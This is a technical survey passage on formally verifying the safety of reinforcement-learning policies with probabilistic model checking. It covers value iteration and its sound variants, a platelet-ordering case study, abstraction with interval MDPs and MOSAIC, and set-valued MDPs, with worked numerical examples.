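In a 2026 study of platelet ordering, Gross gives an example with four states, in which state 2 is the goal and state 3 is a failure. In state 0, the agent can take action a0, which leads to state 1 with probability 0.7 and to state 2 with probability 0.3, or action a1, which leads to state 1 with probability 0.4 and to state 3 with probability 0.6. State 1 has only one action, which leads to state 2 with probability 0.8 and to state 3 with probability 0.2. A policy that takes a0 in state 0 therefore fails with probability $0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$, and one that takes a1 fails with probability $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.68$.

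COOL-MC, which Gross and three colleagues released in 2022, does the same for trained networks. It starts in the initial state, runs the network to get an action, and adds every state that action can lead to, with its probability. It repeats this for each new state until no new ones appear. It leaves out states that the agent could reach only through actions the network doesn't choose. The result is the Markov chain that the policy induces, and Storm computes the failure probability from it.

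COOL-MC evaluates the network without analysing its inner workings, so the network can have any architecture. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of states. The number of ReLUs, which largely determines how much computation the verifiers in the previous section need, affects only how long each evaluation takes.

### Two formulas in PCTL

Engineers state the requirement in probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL. A typical safety requirement for the platelet model is

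$$P_{\leq 0.05}(\lozenge^{\leq 200}\ \mathit{empty}).$$

The formula means that the stock runs out within 200 steps with probability at most 0.05. The diamond means "eventually", and the superscript sets the horizon. Without the superscript, the horizon is unlimited.

The other common operator is $U$, for "until":

$$P_{\geq 0.99}(\neg \mathit{collision}\ U\ \mathit{goal}).$$

The requirement is that, with probability at least 0.99, the robot reaches the goal without colliding on the way. A robot that never moves might satisfy a limit on eventual collisions, but it fails this requirement because it never reaches the goal.

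If the engineer writes $P_{=?}$ instead of a threshold, Storm returns the probability itself. She can also apply a formula to the MDP before choosing a policy. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) defines a formula as holding for an MDP only if every possible policy satisfies it.

### Why stopping early understates the risk

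For a finite horizon, the model checker runs the recursion for $P_k(s)$ given earlier for $k$ rounds. For an unlimited horizon, it repeats the recursion until the values seem to settle. This is value iteration, the default method in PRISM and Storm when Quatmann and Katoen studied it in 2018. Since $P_k(s)$ counts only failures within $k$ steps, it approaches the true value from below.

Consider a chain that stays put with probability 0.998, fails with probability 0.001 and reaches the goal with probability 0.001. Failure and success are equally likely at every step, so the failure probability over unlimited time is 0.5. After $k$ iterations, value iteration gives

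$$P_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - 0.998^k),$$

which is only 0.09 after 100 iterations.

The usual rule is to stop once two successive values differ by less than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.001, the calculation stops after two iterations and returns 0.002, which is 1/250 of the correct value. With a threshold of $10^{-6}$, it stops after about 3,450 iterations and returns 0.4995. This error is small but still about 500 times the threshold. The threshold doesn't limit the error because, in a slow chain, the value changes little at each iteration even when it is far from the answer.

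This also happens in real tools. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) used PRISM and Storm to compute a probability whose true value was 0.75. They requested a precision of $10^{-6}$, but both tools returned 0.7248. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), nobody knew a reliable stopping rule for such queries until a few years earlier, and every tool used a best-effort one.

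An underestimate is conservative if the query is the probability of reaching a goal, but it can make an unsafe policy look safe if the query is the probability of failure.

### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration solves the problem by also computing an upper bound. In the example, after 100 iterations, a run has failed with probability 0.091, reached the goal with probability 0.091, and is still undecided with probability 0.819. Treating every undecided run as safe gives a lower bound of 0.091 on the failure probability, and treating them all as failures gives an upper bound of 0.909. The true value lies between these bounds, and the wide gap shows the engineer that 100 iterations are not enough.

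The calculation stops when the two bounds are close together. For this chain, they come within $2 \times 10^{-6}$ of each other after 6,555 iterations, so their midpoint is within $10^{-6}$ of the true value. For a sound safety guarantee, the engineer should report the upper bound.

The model checker first has to find all states from which failure is impossible and set their value to 0. Otherwise, a run that cycles safely forever would always count as undecided, and the upper bound would never come down. If the model is an MDP whose choices have not been fixed by a policy, the checker also merges groups of states in which some policy could cycle forever.

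Interval iteration can be slow. On the model where the tools returned 0.7248, it gave a correct answer but needed roughly 300,000 iterations. Quatmann and Katoen therefore designed sound value iteration, which makes a better estimate of what happens to the undecided runs. Let $x_k(s)$ be the probability of failing within $k$ steps from state $s$, and $y_k(s)$ the probability of still being undecided after $k$ steps. Suppose that $p$ is the highest failure probability of any undecided state, and that state $s^*$ has it. A run from $s^*$ either fails within $k$ steps or is still undecided, and in that case its failure probability is at most $p$. Therefore

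$$p \leq x_k(s^*) + y_k(s^*)\,p, \quad\text{so}\quad p \leq \frac{x_k(s^*)}{1-y_k(s^*)}.$$

The checker does not know which state is $s^*$, so it takes the largest such ratio over all undecided states. The smallest ratio gives a lower bound by the same argument. If $P(s)$ is the failure probability over unlimited time, then

$$x_k(s) + y_k(s)\min_{s'}\frac{x_k(s')}{1-y_k(s')} \;\leq\; P(s) \;\leq\; x_k(s) + y_k(s)\max_{s'}\frac{x_k(s')}{1-y_k(s')},$$

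provided that every $y_k(s')$ is below 1. The example chain has a single undecided state, with $x_1 = 0.001$ and $y_1 = 0.998$. The ratio is $0.001/0.002 = 0.5$, so both bounds equal the true value after one iteration. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) has a similar example, in which sound value iteration needs one iteration and the interval method 682. Gains on realistic models are usually smaller, because the ratios differ between states. Over 130 benchmark queries, Quatmann and Katoen measured an average speed-up of about 20%.

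A correct algorithm can still have a faulty implementation. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) report that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has a subtle omission that affects one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark set. They also found that one tool's interval iteration for expected rewards never finishes on some inputs. Their own implementation of interval iteration has a machine-checked proof that covers the algorithm, the compiled code and rounding, and it is competitive in speed with unverified tools.

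### A blood bank's ordering policy

Platelets keep for only about five days, so a blood bank wastes them if it orders too many and endangers patients if it orders too few. In the platelet study, Gross modelled a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. Each state records the day of the week, the stock at each of five ages, the pending order, and whether the next event is an order or the day's demand. The store holds at most 30 units, and demand is random, with a different average for each weekday. Gross trained a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons and used COOL-MC to check it over 200 steps, which cover 100 days at two steps per day.

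The probability of running out of platelets (a stockout) was 0.029, and the probability of filling the store, which risks waste, was 0.0105. The full MDP has 1,684,220 states, but the chain for the stockout query includes only the 5,209 that the trained policy reaches. Because the horizon is finite, the result does not depend on a stopping rule.

Gross also used the until operator to compute the probability that the stock runs out without first falling below five units. It was 0.015, or about half of all stockouts. A low-stock alarm at five units would give the staff no warning in those cases. An engineer could have estimated the overall stockout rate from simulations, but the until query separates two kinds of stockout that call for different remedies.

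The lowest stockout probability that any policy can achieve in this model is about $3 \times 10^{-10}$, about 90 million times lower than the trained network's. Storm computed this figure from the full MDP and can also return the policy that achieves it, which raises the question of why one would train a network when the states can be listed. Gross answers that the full MDP soon becomes too large to solve as the model grows, while the chain of a single policy stays manageable for longer. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) makes the same argument for a medical treatment model. The argument is correct for larger models, but in the platelet model the blood bank would do better with the computed policy if its only aim were to avoid stockouts.

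### How quickly the states multiply

The advantage of building only the policy's chain varies greatly between models. The table compares the platelet model with a task from the 2022 paper on COOL-MC, in which an agent must avoid two moving obstacles on a grid.

| Model | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Transitions in the MDP | Transitions in the chain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
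| Platelets | 1,684,220 | 5,209 | 20,369,593 | 41,987 | Checked |
| Grid, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 | Checked |
| Grid, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 211,956,692 | 52,433,826 | Checked |
| Grid, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 359,797,152 | 89,198,366 | Failed |

The platelet policy visits 0.3% of the states, because sensible orders keep the stock within a narrow range. On the grid, the obstacles move at random and the policy visits at least 93% of the states. The chain still has only a quarter of the full MDP's transitions, so the 10 × 10 grid fit on a laptop with 8 GB of memory when the full MDP did not. Building the chain took 3,106 seconds, and checking it took 226 seconds.

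A larger computer would only postpone the problem. Three objects on an $n \times n$ grid have $n^6$ joint positions, so going from 10 × 10 to 12 × 12 triples the number of states. Adding a third obstacle to the 10 × 10 grid would multiply the number of states by 100, to 100 million. A continuous state space cannot be listed, so the engineer needs an abstraction.

### Policies written by language models

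Model checking does not depend on how the network was produced. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had large language models write the weights of small policy networks directly as numbers, without training the networks. The language model receives the PRISM code, the PCTL requirement and a description of the task. It can then correct the network using a list of states with their optimal actions. Storm then checks the policy, and if the policy fails the requirement, the language model receives the computed probability and tries again.

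Gross tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro on three tasks, with three runs each. All 18 networks achieved the best possible probability of success on the first attempt. Two of the networks took an optimal action in only 39% of the states, but the other states did not affect the result.

High accuracy does not guarantee safety either. In another test, a taxi had to complete two jobs without carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The language model then corrected the network using the list of optimal actions, which raised its accuracy to 98.4% but lowered its probability of meeting the requirement to 0. One round of feedback from Storm restored that probability to 1. Accuracy has the same defect as the volume of unsafe inputs because it gives every state equal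 weight.

A verified policy can also fail once the task changes. Gross took six taxi networks written for two jobs and checked them on three jobs. Four networks completed all three jobs with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. The two-job check could not have revealed these failures because it ends when the second job does.

These networks have at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the largest model has 16,496 states. The tasks may also have been in the language models' training data, since the PRISM files are public. Even with networks this small, 40 of the language models' 95 answers had the wrong shape, usually because a weight matrix had a few rows too many or too few.

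### Policies with memory

An agent that sees only part of the state may have to remember earlier observations. The standard model for this is the partially observable MDP (POMDP), and a common policy for it is a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of continuous values from one step to the next as its memory. The environment's state and the network's memory can therefore form infinitely many combinations, even if the environment has only a few states.

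*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) makes an RNN's memory finite by inserting a small network that compresses it into $B$ values, each −1, 0 or 1. This leaves at most $3^B$ memory states, and simulated runs show which of them occur and how they follow one another. The result is a finite-state controller, a table that gives the action probabilities and the next memory state for each observation. The controller and the POMDP together form an ordinary Markov chain, which a model checker can analyse.

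Even a small memory can let a controller meet a requirement it would otherwise fail. In one example, three states look identical to the agent, which must reach a target with probability at least 0.9. A controller with two memory states can satisfy this requirement by alternating between up and down, while a controller with one can only choose between them at random and falls short.

If the controller fails the check, the method either gives it more memory or retrains the network on data from the violation. *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) already used this kind of retraining, but Carr and colleagues had to design the memory by hand for each application. The newer method was up to three orders of magnitude faster than established POMDP solvers and came within 2% of the best known values.

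As with any replacement policy, the guarantee does not extend to the original network. The memory also multiplies the number of states. For an environment with 1,000 states, $B=3$ gives a chain with up to 27,000 states, and $B=10$ gives one with up to 59 million.

### Wrong probabilities and retraining on counterexamples

A model checker treats the transition probabilities as exact, and small errors in them can have large effects. If the true probability of failing at each step in the earlier chain is 0.002 instead of 0.001, and the probability of staying put is 0.997, the probability of eventually failing is 0.67 instead of 0.5. In the platelet study, the demand figures come from a single region, and Gross cut off daily demand at 20 units, which removes the rare days on which a stockout is most likely. He warns that the results may not carry over to other hospitals. *Probabilistic Model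 Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows that Storm can also work with transition probabilities known only to lie within intervals, but the user still has to justify those intervals.

When the probabilities are unknown, a model checker can still help to train a safer policy. Ji and Filieri let an agent explore and build a small abstract MDP from the transitions it has seen. If failures become too frequent, the model checker looks for a counterexample, which is a small part of the model in which the agent fails with more than the permitted probability. A single failed run is not a counterexample, because a requirement such as "at most 20% of runs fail" allows some failures. The agent practises offline in a simulation of that part of the model, where failures do no harm, and then returns to the real task.

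They tested the method on four navigation tasks and compared it with standard reinforcement learning.

| Task | Safe runs, standard training | Safe runs, with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete grid | 29.9% | 57.2% |
| Frozen lake | 33.9% | 44.3% |
| Continuous grid | 54.8% | 68.7% |
| Mars rover | 68.1% | 77.5% |

In Ji and Filieri's table, safety violations fell by about 29% on average. They describe the gain as a 40.3% reduction in violations, but that figure is the average relative increase in the share of safe runs. More than half of it comes from the discrete grid, where the share nearly doubled. The comparison covers safety during training. The method gives no verified bound on the final policy because it estimates the transition probabilities from the agent's own experience.

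## Interval abstraction when the states are continuous

In a pole-balancing task, an engineer can compute the failure probability from a single exact starting point, even though the pole's angle and speed are continuous. If each action has two possible outcomes, there are at most $2^7 = 128$ possible seven-step runs, and she can follow all of them. But the pole may start anywhere within a range of angles and speeds, and each start leads to different runs.

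MOSAIC, which Bacci and Parker published in 2020, analyzes a range of initial states at once. It groups states into boxes and builds a finite MDP whose states are these boxes. The failure probability of a box in that MDP is an upper bound on the true failure probability from every state in the box.

### Faults as sequences of actions

The environment model is a function $E(s,a)$ that gives the exact next state when the hardware carries out action $a$ in state $s$. A separate fault model $f$ maps each action the policy chooses to the action sequences the hardware may carry out instead, with their probabilities. A sticky action $a$ becomes $aa$ with probability $p$. An unresponsive motor produces the empty sequence with probability $p$, which leaves the state unchanged. The same format could describe a motor that sometimes pushes the wrong way.

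The whole sequence takes place within one time step, so the next state after a sticky action is $E(E(s,a),a)$. MOSAIC relies on the fact that the fault probabilities depend only on the chosen action. If the policy chooses the same action in two states, the push is equally likely to stick in both, and only the resulting states differ.

### Cutting a box by the chosen action

A box is a set of states in which each variable lies within an interval. For the pendulum, it is a rectangle of angles and angular velocities. The policy may choose different actions in different parts of a box, so MOSAIC first cuts the box into pieces that each have a single action.

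To find the pieces for an action $a$, Bacci and Parker add an "action layer" to the end of the network. Its output is negative if the network chooses $a$ and positive if it does not. MOSAIC uses bound propagation to compute a lower and an upper bound on this output over the box. If the upper bound is negative, the policy chooses $a$ everywhere in the box. If the lower bound is positive, it never chooses $a$ there. Otherwise the algorithm halves the box along its longest side and repeats the test on each half. The algorithm keeps every region because it needs all of them, whereas ordinary branch and bound discards regions that cannot contain the best value.

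A cart on a track has a position $x$ between −1 and 1 m. The network scores the action "left" as $x$ and "right" as $-x$, so it pushes left when $x$ is positive and right when $x$ is negative. We assume it also pushes right at 0. For "left", the action layer can output the score of "right" minus the score of "left", $-x - x = -2x$. Over the whole range, this difference lies between −2 and 2, so the bounds don't determine the action. If the range is split at 0, the difference is negative for $x > 0$ and positive for $x < 0$.

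In a real network, the boundary between two actions rarely lines up with the edges of the boxes, so the algorithm stops cutting once the boxes reach a set precision. Some thin boxes along the boundary may still be undecided, and the analysis has to allow every action that remains possible in them for the bound to hold.

### Building the MDP

For each piece and each action sequence, MOSAIC computes a box that contains every possible next state. It uses interval arithmetic, so it only works for environments whose equations can take intervals as inputs. The new box becomes a state of the MDP, and MOSAIC cuts it into pieces too. It stops exploring at the horizon, or earlier if a box contains a failure state. MOSAIC counts such a box as a failure, even if most of it is safe.

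Suppose that an ordinary push moves the cart by 1 m, that a push sticks with probability 0.2 and then moves it by 2 m, and that the cart fails if it is more than 1.5 m from the centre. From the right half of the range, an ordinary push leads to positions between −1 and 0. A sticky push leads to positions between −2 and −1, which include failures. The second step is the mirror image of the first, so the bound over two steps is

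$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.36.$$

Each box in the MDP has one choice for each of its pieces. The analysis tracks which box the state is in but not where in the box it lies, so the choice represents this unknown position and not a decision that anyone makes in the real system. PRISM computes the maximum failure probability over all choices, which covers the worst position.

The true probability is lower. If the cart starts less than 0.5 m to the right of the centre, it fails only if the first push sticks, which has probability 0.2. After an ordinary first push, a sticky second push takes it no further than 1.5 m. If it starts more than 0.5 m to the right, it survives a sticky first push and fails only if the first push is ordinary and the second sticks, which has probability 0.16. No start can fail in both ways, but the large box combines the two and adds their probabilities.

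### Why the bound holds

Write $\hat P_k(B)$ for the maximum probability of failure within $k$ steps from box $B$ in the MDP. It is 1 if $B$ contains a failure state, and 0 if $B$ contains none and $k=0$. Otherwise, let $B_1, B_2, \ldots$ be the pieces of $B$, let $a_j$ be the action that the policy chooses in $B_j$, and let $\hat E(B_j,w)$ be the box that contains every state reachable from $B_j$ by the action sequence $w$. Then

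$$\hat P_k(B) = \max_j \sum_w f(a_j)(w)\; \hat P_{k-1}\big(\hat E(B_j,w)\big).$$

Bacci and Parker's theorem states that $P_k(s) \leq \hat P_k(B)$ for every state $s$ in $B$. The proof is by induction on the number of steps:

- With no steps left, $P_0(s)$ is 1 only if $s$ is a failure state. In that case $B$ contains a failure state, so $\hat P_0(B)$ is also 1.
- With $k$ steps left, $s$ lies in some piece $B_j$. For each sequence $w$, the true next state lies in the box $\hat E(B_j,w)$, so by the induction hypothesis its failure probability over $k-1$ steps is at most that of the box. The fault probabilities are the same on both sides, so the inequality still holds after averaging. The maximum over pieces can only make the bound larger.

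The proof puts no limit on the size of the boxes. Larger boxes make the bound looser but never invalid.

### Refining the boxes

If the bound for an initial box exceeds the threshold $p_{safe}$, MOSAIC splits the box and rebuilds the part of the MDP that follows from it. It repeats this until no unsafe initial boxes remain or the boxes reach a minimum size.

In the example, a cut at 0.5 m is enough to make each bound equal the true worst case for its box. From positions between 0 and 0.5 m, a sticky first push still leads to a box that contains failures. An ordinary push leads to positions between −1 and −0.5 m, from which a sticky push is safe, so the bound falls to 0.2. For positions between 0.5 and 1 m, it falls to 0.16. With a threshold of 0.18, the engineer could certify the box from 0.5 to 1 m, whereas before the cut she could certify nothing.

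### Seven steps of a pendulum

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on a pendulum, which has two state variables, and on a pole balanced on a cart, which has four. They trained a network for each task with DQN, an algorithm that learns to predict the value of each action, and set the probability of a sticky action to 0.2.

| | Pendulum | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 |
| Horizon | 7 steps | 7 steps |
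| Boxes in the initial abstraction | up to 160,000 | up to 75,000 |
| Boxes after 50 refinements | 225,000 | not reported |
| Time | about 50 minutes | about 30 minutes |

For part of the pendulum's initial range, the upper bound was zero, and refinement enlarged that part. A bound of zero means that no pattern of sticking can cause a failure within seven steps, not even seven sticky actions in a row, which have a probability of about 0.00001. For the cart and pole, most of the initial range had a bound close to 0. Bacci's doctoral thesis, *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), adds that the bound reached 0.33 in a few regions. These regions might be dangerous, or their boxes might be too large.

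The horizon is very short. At the usual time step of 0.02 seconds, seven steps of the cart and pole last 0.14 seconds, while the training runs lasted up to 1,000 steps. Bacci reports that the analysis timed out at every longer horizon, because the number of boxes grows exponentially with the horizon. If the number of boxes in the pendulum's abstraction grew from one to 160,000 by a constant factor per step, that factor was about 5.5, and ten steps would need about 27 million boxes.

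Bacci also compared the abstraction with enumerating states to three decimal places. Enumeration took more than five hours for horizons beyond six steps, and its result would be weaker because it does not cover the states between the listed ones.

### Policies that choose at random

In their 2022 paper, Bacci and Parker verify stochastic policies, which are useful, for example, against an opponent who could exploit predictable behaviour. MOSAIC's MDP can't represent such a policy because a network's action probabilities change from state to state, whereas a sticky action has the same probability everywhere. If the probability of braking varies between 0.5 and 0.9 within a box, no single number is correct for the whole box.

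Averaging the transitions of grouped states is unsafe. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a paper on grouping the states of a finite MDP, gives an example in which the highest probability of reaching one state is 0.6. Grouping two states and averaging their transitions lowers the computed probability to 0.5, and adding a third state to the group raises it to 1. If reaching that state were a failure, the first grouping would make the system look safer than it is.

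Bacci and Parker use an interval MDP instead, in which each transition has a lower and an upper bound on its probability. The transition from piece $B_j$ to the box that follows action $a$ has the interval

$$[\pi_L(B_j,a),\ \pi_U(B_j,a)],$$

where $\pi_L$ and $\pi_U$ are the lowest and highest probabilities with which the policy may choose $a$ in that piece. If several actions lead to the same box, their bounds add up. The actual probabilities can be any numbers within the intervals that sum to 1.

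### Solving an interval MDP

Robust value iteration computes the worst case over all permitted probabilities. It works like the ordinary recursion, but at each step it also maximises over the probabilities:

$$\hat P_k(B) = \max_j\ \max_{p}\ \sum_{B'} p(B')\,\hat P_{k-1}(B').$$

Here $p$ ranges over all distributions that lie within the intervals for piece $B_j$. The algorithm computes the inner maximum without a search. It gives every successor its lower bound, then adds the remaining probability to the most dangerous successor until that successor reaches its upper bound, then to the next most dangerous, and so on.

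Suppose three successors have failure probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and their transition intervals are [0.1, 0.3], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.6]. The lower bounds add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 to distribute. The first successor gets 0.2, which brings it to its limit of 0.3. The second gets the other 0.2, which brings it to 0.4, and the third stays at 0.3. The result is $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.19$.

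The 2022 paper proves that this maximum is again an upper bound on the true failure probability, but the proof mistakenly gives every transition its upper bound at the same time. In the example, these upper bounds add up to 1.5, so they are not a probability distribution. The theorem is still true. For any state $s$ in the piece, the policy's actual probabilities lie within the intervals and sum to 1, so the inner maximum is at least as large as the average under those probabilities. The rest of the induction works as it does for MOSAIC.

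To see how the uncertainty accumulates, take a box from which the policy fails at each step with a probability between 0.01 and 0.05, and otherwise returns to the same box. The upper bound over three steps is

$$1 - 0.95^3 = 0.143.$$

We can now split the box into a calm half, where the failure probability per step is between 0.01 and 0.02, and a risky half, where it is between 0.04 and 0.05. If runs in the calm half stay there, their bound falls to $1-0.98^3 = 0.059$. If runs from the risky half always move to the calm half after one step, their bound is $1 - 0.95 \times 0.98^2 = 0.088$. An engineer with a threshold of 0.1 could then certify the entire box. But if runs in the risky half can stay there, its bound remains 0.143, and the engineer could certify only the calm half.

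### Bounding the action probabilities of a network

The last layer of the network outputs a number $z_i$, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{i \neq j} e^{z_i - z_j}}.$$

This function is not linear, so mixed-integer programming cannot handle it directly. Bacci and Parker therefore bound the logits by solving two optimisation problems per action, then derive bounds on the probabilities from the logit bounds.

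The right-hand form of the softmax shows how. The probability $p_j$ rises with the action's own logit and falls as any other logit rises. If each $z_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, then $p_j$ is highest when its own logit is at its upper bound and all the others are at their lower bounds, and lowest in the opposite case:

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{i \neq j} e^{u_i - l_j}} \;\leq\; p_j \;\leq\; \frac{1}{1+\sum_{i \neq j} e^{l_i - u_j}}.$$

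With two actions whose logits lie in [1, 2] and [0, 1], the first action's probability is at least $1/(1+e^{0}) = 0.50$ and at most $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.88$. (The upper-bound formula printed in the paper has $1-l_i$ in place of $l_i$. It would give 0.73 here, which is too low if the network can reach both extremes in the same state.)

These bounds are sound, but they can be loose because the logits may reach their extremes in different states. Suppose that the two logits are $1+t$ and $t$, where $t$ varies from 0 to 1 within the box. Their difference is always 1, so the true probability of the first action is 0.73 everywhere, but the bounds allow anything from 0.50 to 0.88. An engineer could avoid this imprecision by using the optimiser to find the range of $z_i - z_j$ directly, since the difference is linear in the logits. For two actions, that would give the exact range of probabilities.

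### Choosing where to cut

Within a large region, the interval for an action's probability can be as wide as [0, 1], which gives no information about the policy. Bacci and Parker therefore limit the spread $\pi_U - \pi_L$ to a threshold $\phi$ and split any region that exceeds it for some action. Solving the optimisation problems is slow, so the method first runs the network on 1,000 random states from the region. If the spread among those samples exceeds $\phi$, it splits the region immediately. Otherwise it computes the exact bounds on the logits to check whether the region needs splitting.

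MOSAIC always halves a box along its longest side. The newer method looks for a cut that separates states where an action is likely from those where it is unlikely. It projects the samples onto each direction of the region's template and sorts them. For each possible cut, it labels the samples on one side 1 and those on the other side 0, and measures how well the labels $y_i$ match the action's probabilities $p_i$ in the $m$ samples by the cross-entropy

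$$H = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big( y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \big).$$

For four samples with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, a cut in the middle gives 0.16, and a cut after the first or third sample gives 0.51. The method chooses the cut and direction with the lowest value. It also enforces a minimum width because some cuts would otherwise produce very thin slices and far too many regions.

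The sampling cannot make the result unsound. It only decides where to cut, and the probability bounds come from the optimiser.

A small spread at each step does not guarantee a small spread over a whole run. Bacci's thesis incorrectly claims that if the spread is below $\phi$ at each of $k$ steps, the spread of the path's probability is below $\phi^k$. If an action's probability lies in [0.5, 0.9] at each of two steps, the probability of taking it twice lies in [0.25, 0.81], so the spread grows from 0.4 to 0.56.

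### One policy, many bounds

Bacci and Parker tested the method on three tasks. In the first, a paddle can hit a ball downwards to keep it bouncing, and failure means the ball stops. In the second, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 m/s, and failure means overtaking it. The third uses a pendulum with three actions. The researchers varied the shape of the regions, the threshold $\phi$ and the use of a shortcut that merges any new region into an earlier one that contains it. Each analysis had a three-hour limit. The table shows some of the results.

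| Task and horizon | Shape | $\phi$ | Merging | Abstract states | Upper bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 20 steps | Boxes | 0.1 | Yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball, 20 steps | Boxes | 0.1 | No | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball, 20 steps | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 6,273 | 0.0 | 33 |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | Boxes | 0.5 | Yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | Octagons | 0.5 | Yes | 3,063 | 0.12 | 30 |
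| Cruise control, 7 steps | Custom template | 0.33 | Yes | 9,234 | 0.47 | 70 |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum, 6 steps | Boxes | 0.5 | Yes | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 |

The 0.63 for the bouncing ball is entirely due to the abstraction, since the analysis with octagons proves that the ball does not stop. Merging is sound because the theorem allows any region that contains the state. But Bacci found that some boxes had grown large enough to contain most of the other states the policy visited, and overlapped the failure region. Every region merged into such a box inherited its high failure probability. The refinement splits regions according to how much the policy's action probabilities vary within them, and it left these boxes whole because the variation was less than $\phi$. Bacci suggests using the failure probabilities to guide the refinement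 instead.

The result for octagons is also weaker evidence about the policy than it seems. A softmax gives every action a positive probability, so if the failure probability is exactly zero, rather than rounded to zero, no sequence of actions can stop the ball within 20 steps and any policy would have passed.

Bacci and Parker tried 12 settings for cruise control and obtained bounds from 0.031 to 0.62. All are valid, so the true worst-case probability is at most 0.031, and the highest bound is at least 20 times too large. An engineer who required a probability of at most 0.05 would have certified the policy in three of the 12 settings. Octagons were usually worth the extra computation time. With merging and $\phi=0.5$, they took one minute longer than boxes and lowered the bound from 0.62 to 0.12. The custom template, whose directions follow the boundaries between the policy's actions, did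 worse with merging because it again produced very large regions.

The pendulum was the hardest task, and the analysis timed out with octagons or with a seventh step. Most of the running time went into building the abstraction rather than solving it. Bacci notes that mixed-integer programming was orders of magnitude slower than the bound propagation in MOSAIC.

### What a high bound means

A high upper bound, like a failed reachability proof, may only mean that the abstraction is too coarse. A lower bound would help, but neither paper provides one. The 2022 method can also minimise over the probabilities in the intervals while still maximising over the pieces of each region. Bacci and Parker warn that the resulting value is not necessarily a lower bound. It describes the worst piece of a region, and the actual state may lie in another piece. The method also counts a whole region as failed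 even if only a corner of it is unsafe.

An engineer can still obtain a valid lower bound on the worst case by computing the failure probability from a few exact starting points. Each calculation takes little computation because the number of possible runs is finite. There are about a million with two actions and 20 steps, and 729 with three actions and six steps. In the cart example, a start at 0.25 m gives 0.2, so the worst case lies between 0.2 and the coarse bound of 0.36. If the two bounds are close, further refinement is pointless and the policy needs more training. If they are far apart, she should try smaller regions or regions of another shape.

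### Premises about the system

Both methods assume known, deterministic equations of motion. The proof can tolerate a bounded error, since each successor region only has to contain the true next state. If every prediction is within 0.01 of the true value, enlarging each region by 0.01 on all sides preserves the guarantee but loosens the bound.

The methods also need a small number of actions. The benchmarks have two or three, and each additional action adds successors at every step. A policy that outputs a steering angle has infinitely many actions, so its state space does not divide into a few pieces with a single action each.

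Random disturbances such as wind are a different problem because a gust can take any value in a range. Each state then has infinitely many possible successors, so we can no longer follow every run from one start. Treating the wind as a bounded error would be sound, but it would assume the worst gust at every step, however unlikely that is.

### Abstractions for continuous noise

Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, consider systems whose next state depends on the current state, the action and a random disturbance with a known distribution. They divide the state space into a fixed set of regions and the disturbances into a finite set of ranges. For each region $s$, action $a$ and range $c$, they compute the set of states that the system can reach, $\text{Reach}(s,a,c)$. The probability of moving from any state in $s$ to a region $r$ is then at least

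$$\sum_{c\,:\,\text{Reach}(s,a,c)\, \subseteq\, r} \Pr(c)$$

and at most the same sum over all ranges $c$ for which $\text{Reach}(s,a,c)$ overlaps $r$. These bounds define an interval MDP. If a gust has five equally likely ranges, one of them certainly leads into $r$ and two others might, the interval is [0.2, 0.6].

Giving each region a separate probability interval loses information. In an example with two state variables, Gracia and Lahijanian divide the disturbance into five ranges with probability 0.2 each. The fifth range always leads to region 5 or region 6, but it may lead to either, so the lower bound on the probability of entering each region is 0. The interval MDP therefore allows a distribution in which the system enters neither region, although the true probability of entering one of them is at least 0.2. If the other four regions were failure states, the interval MDP would give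 an upper bound of 1 on the probability of failure in one step, while the true probability is at most 0.8.

Their solution is a set-valued MDP. It keeps the known probability of each disturbance range and takes the worst case only among the regions that this range can reach:

$$\hat P_k(s) = \sum_c \Pr(c)\, \max_{s' \in S_c} \hat P_{k-1}(s'),$$

where $S_c$ is the set of regions that overlap $\text{Reach}(s,a,c)$. In the example, the fifth range contributes nothing to the failure probability, so the bound is at most 0.8. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same division of states and disturbances, set-valued MDPs give tighter guarantees than interval MDPs. The calculation is also simpler, because it involves no optimisation over distributions. MOSAIC has much the same structure, with a known probability for each fault and a worst case over the positions in the resulting box.

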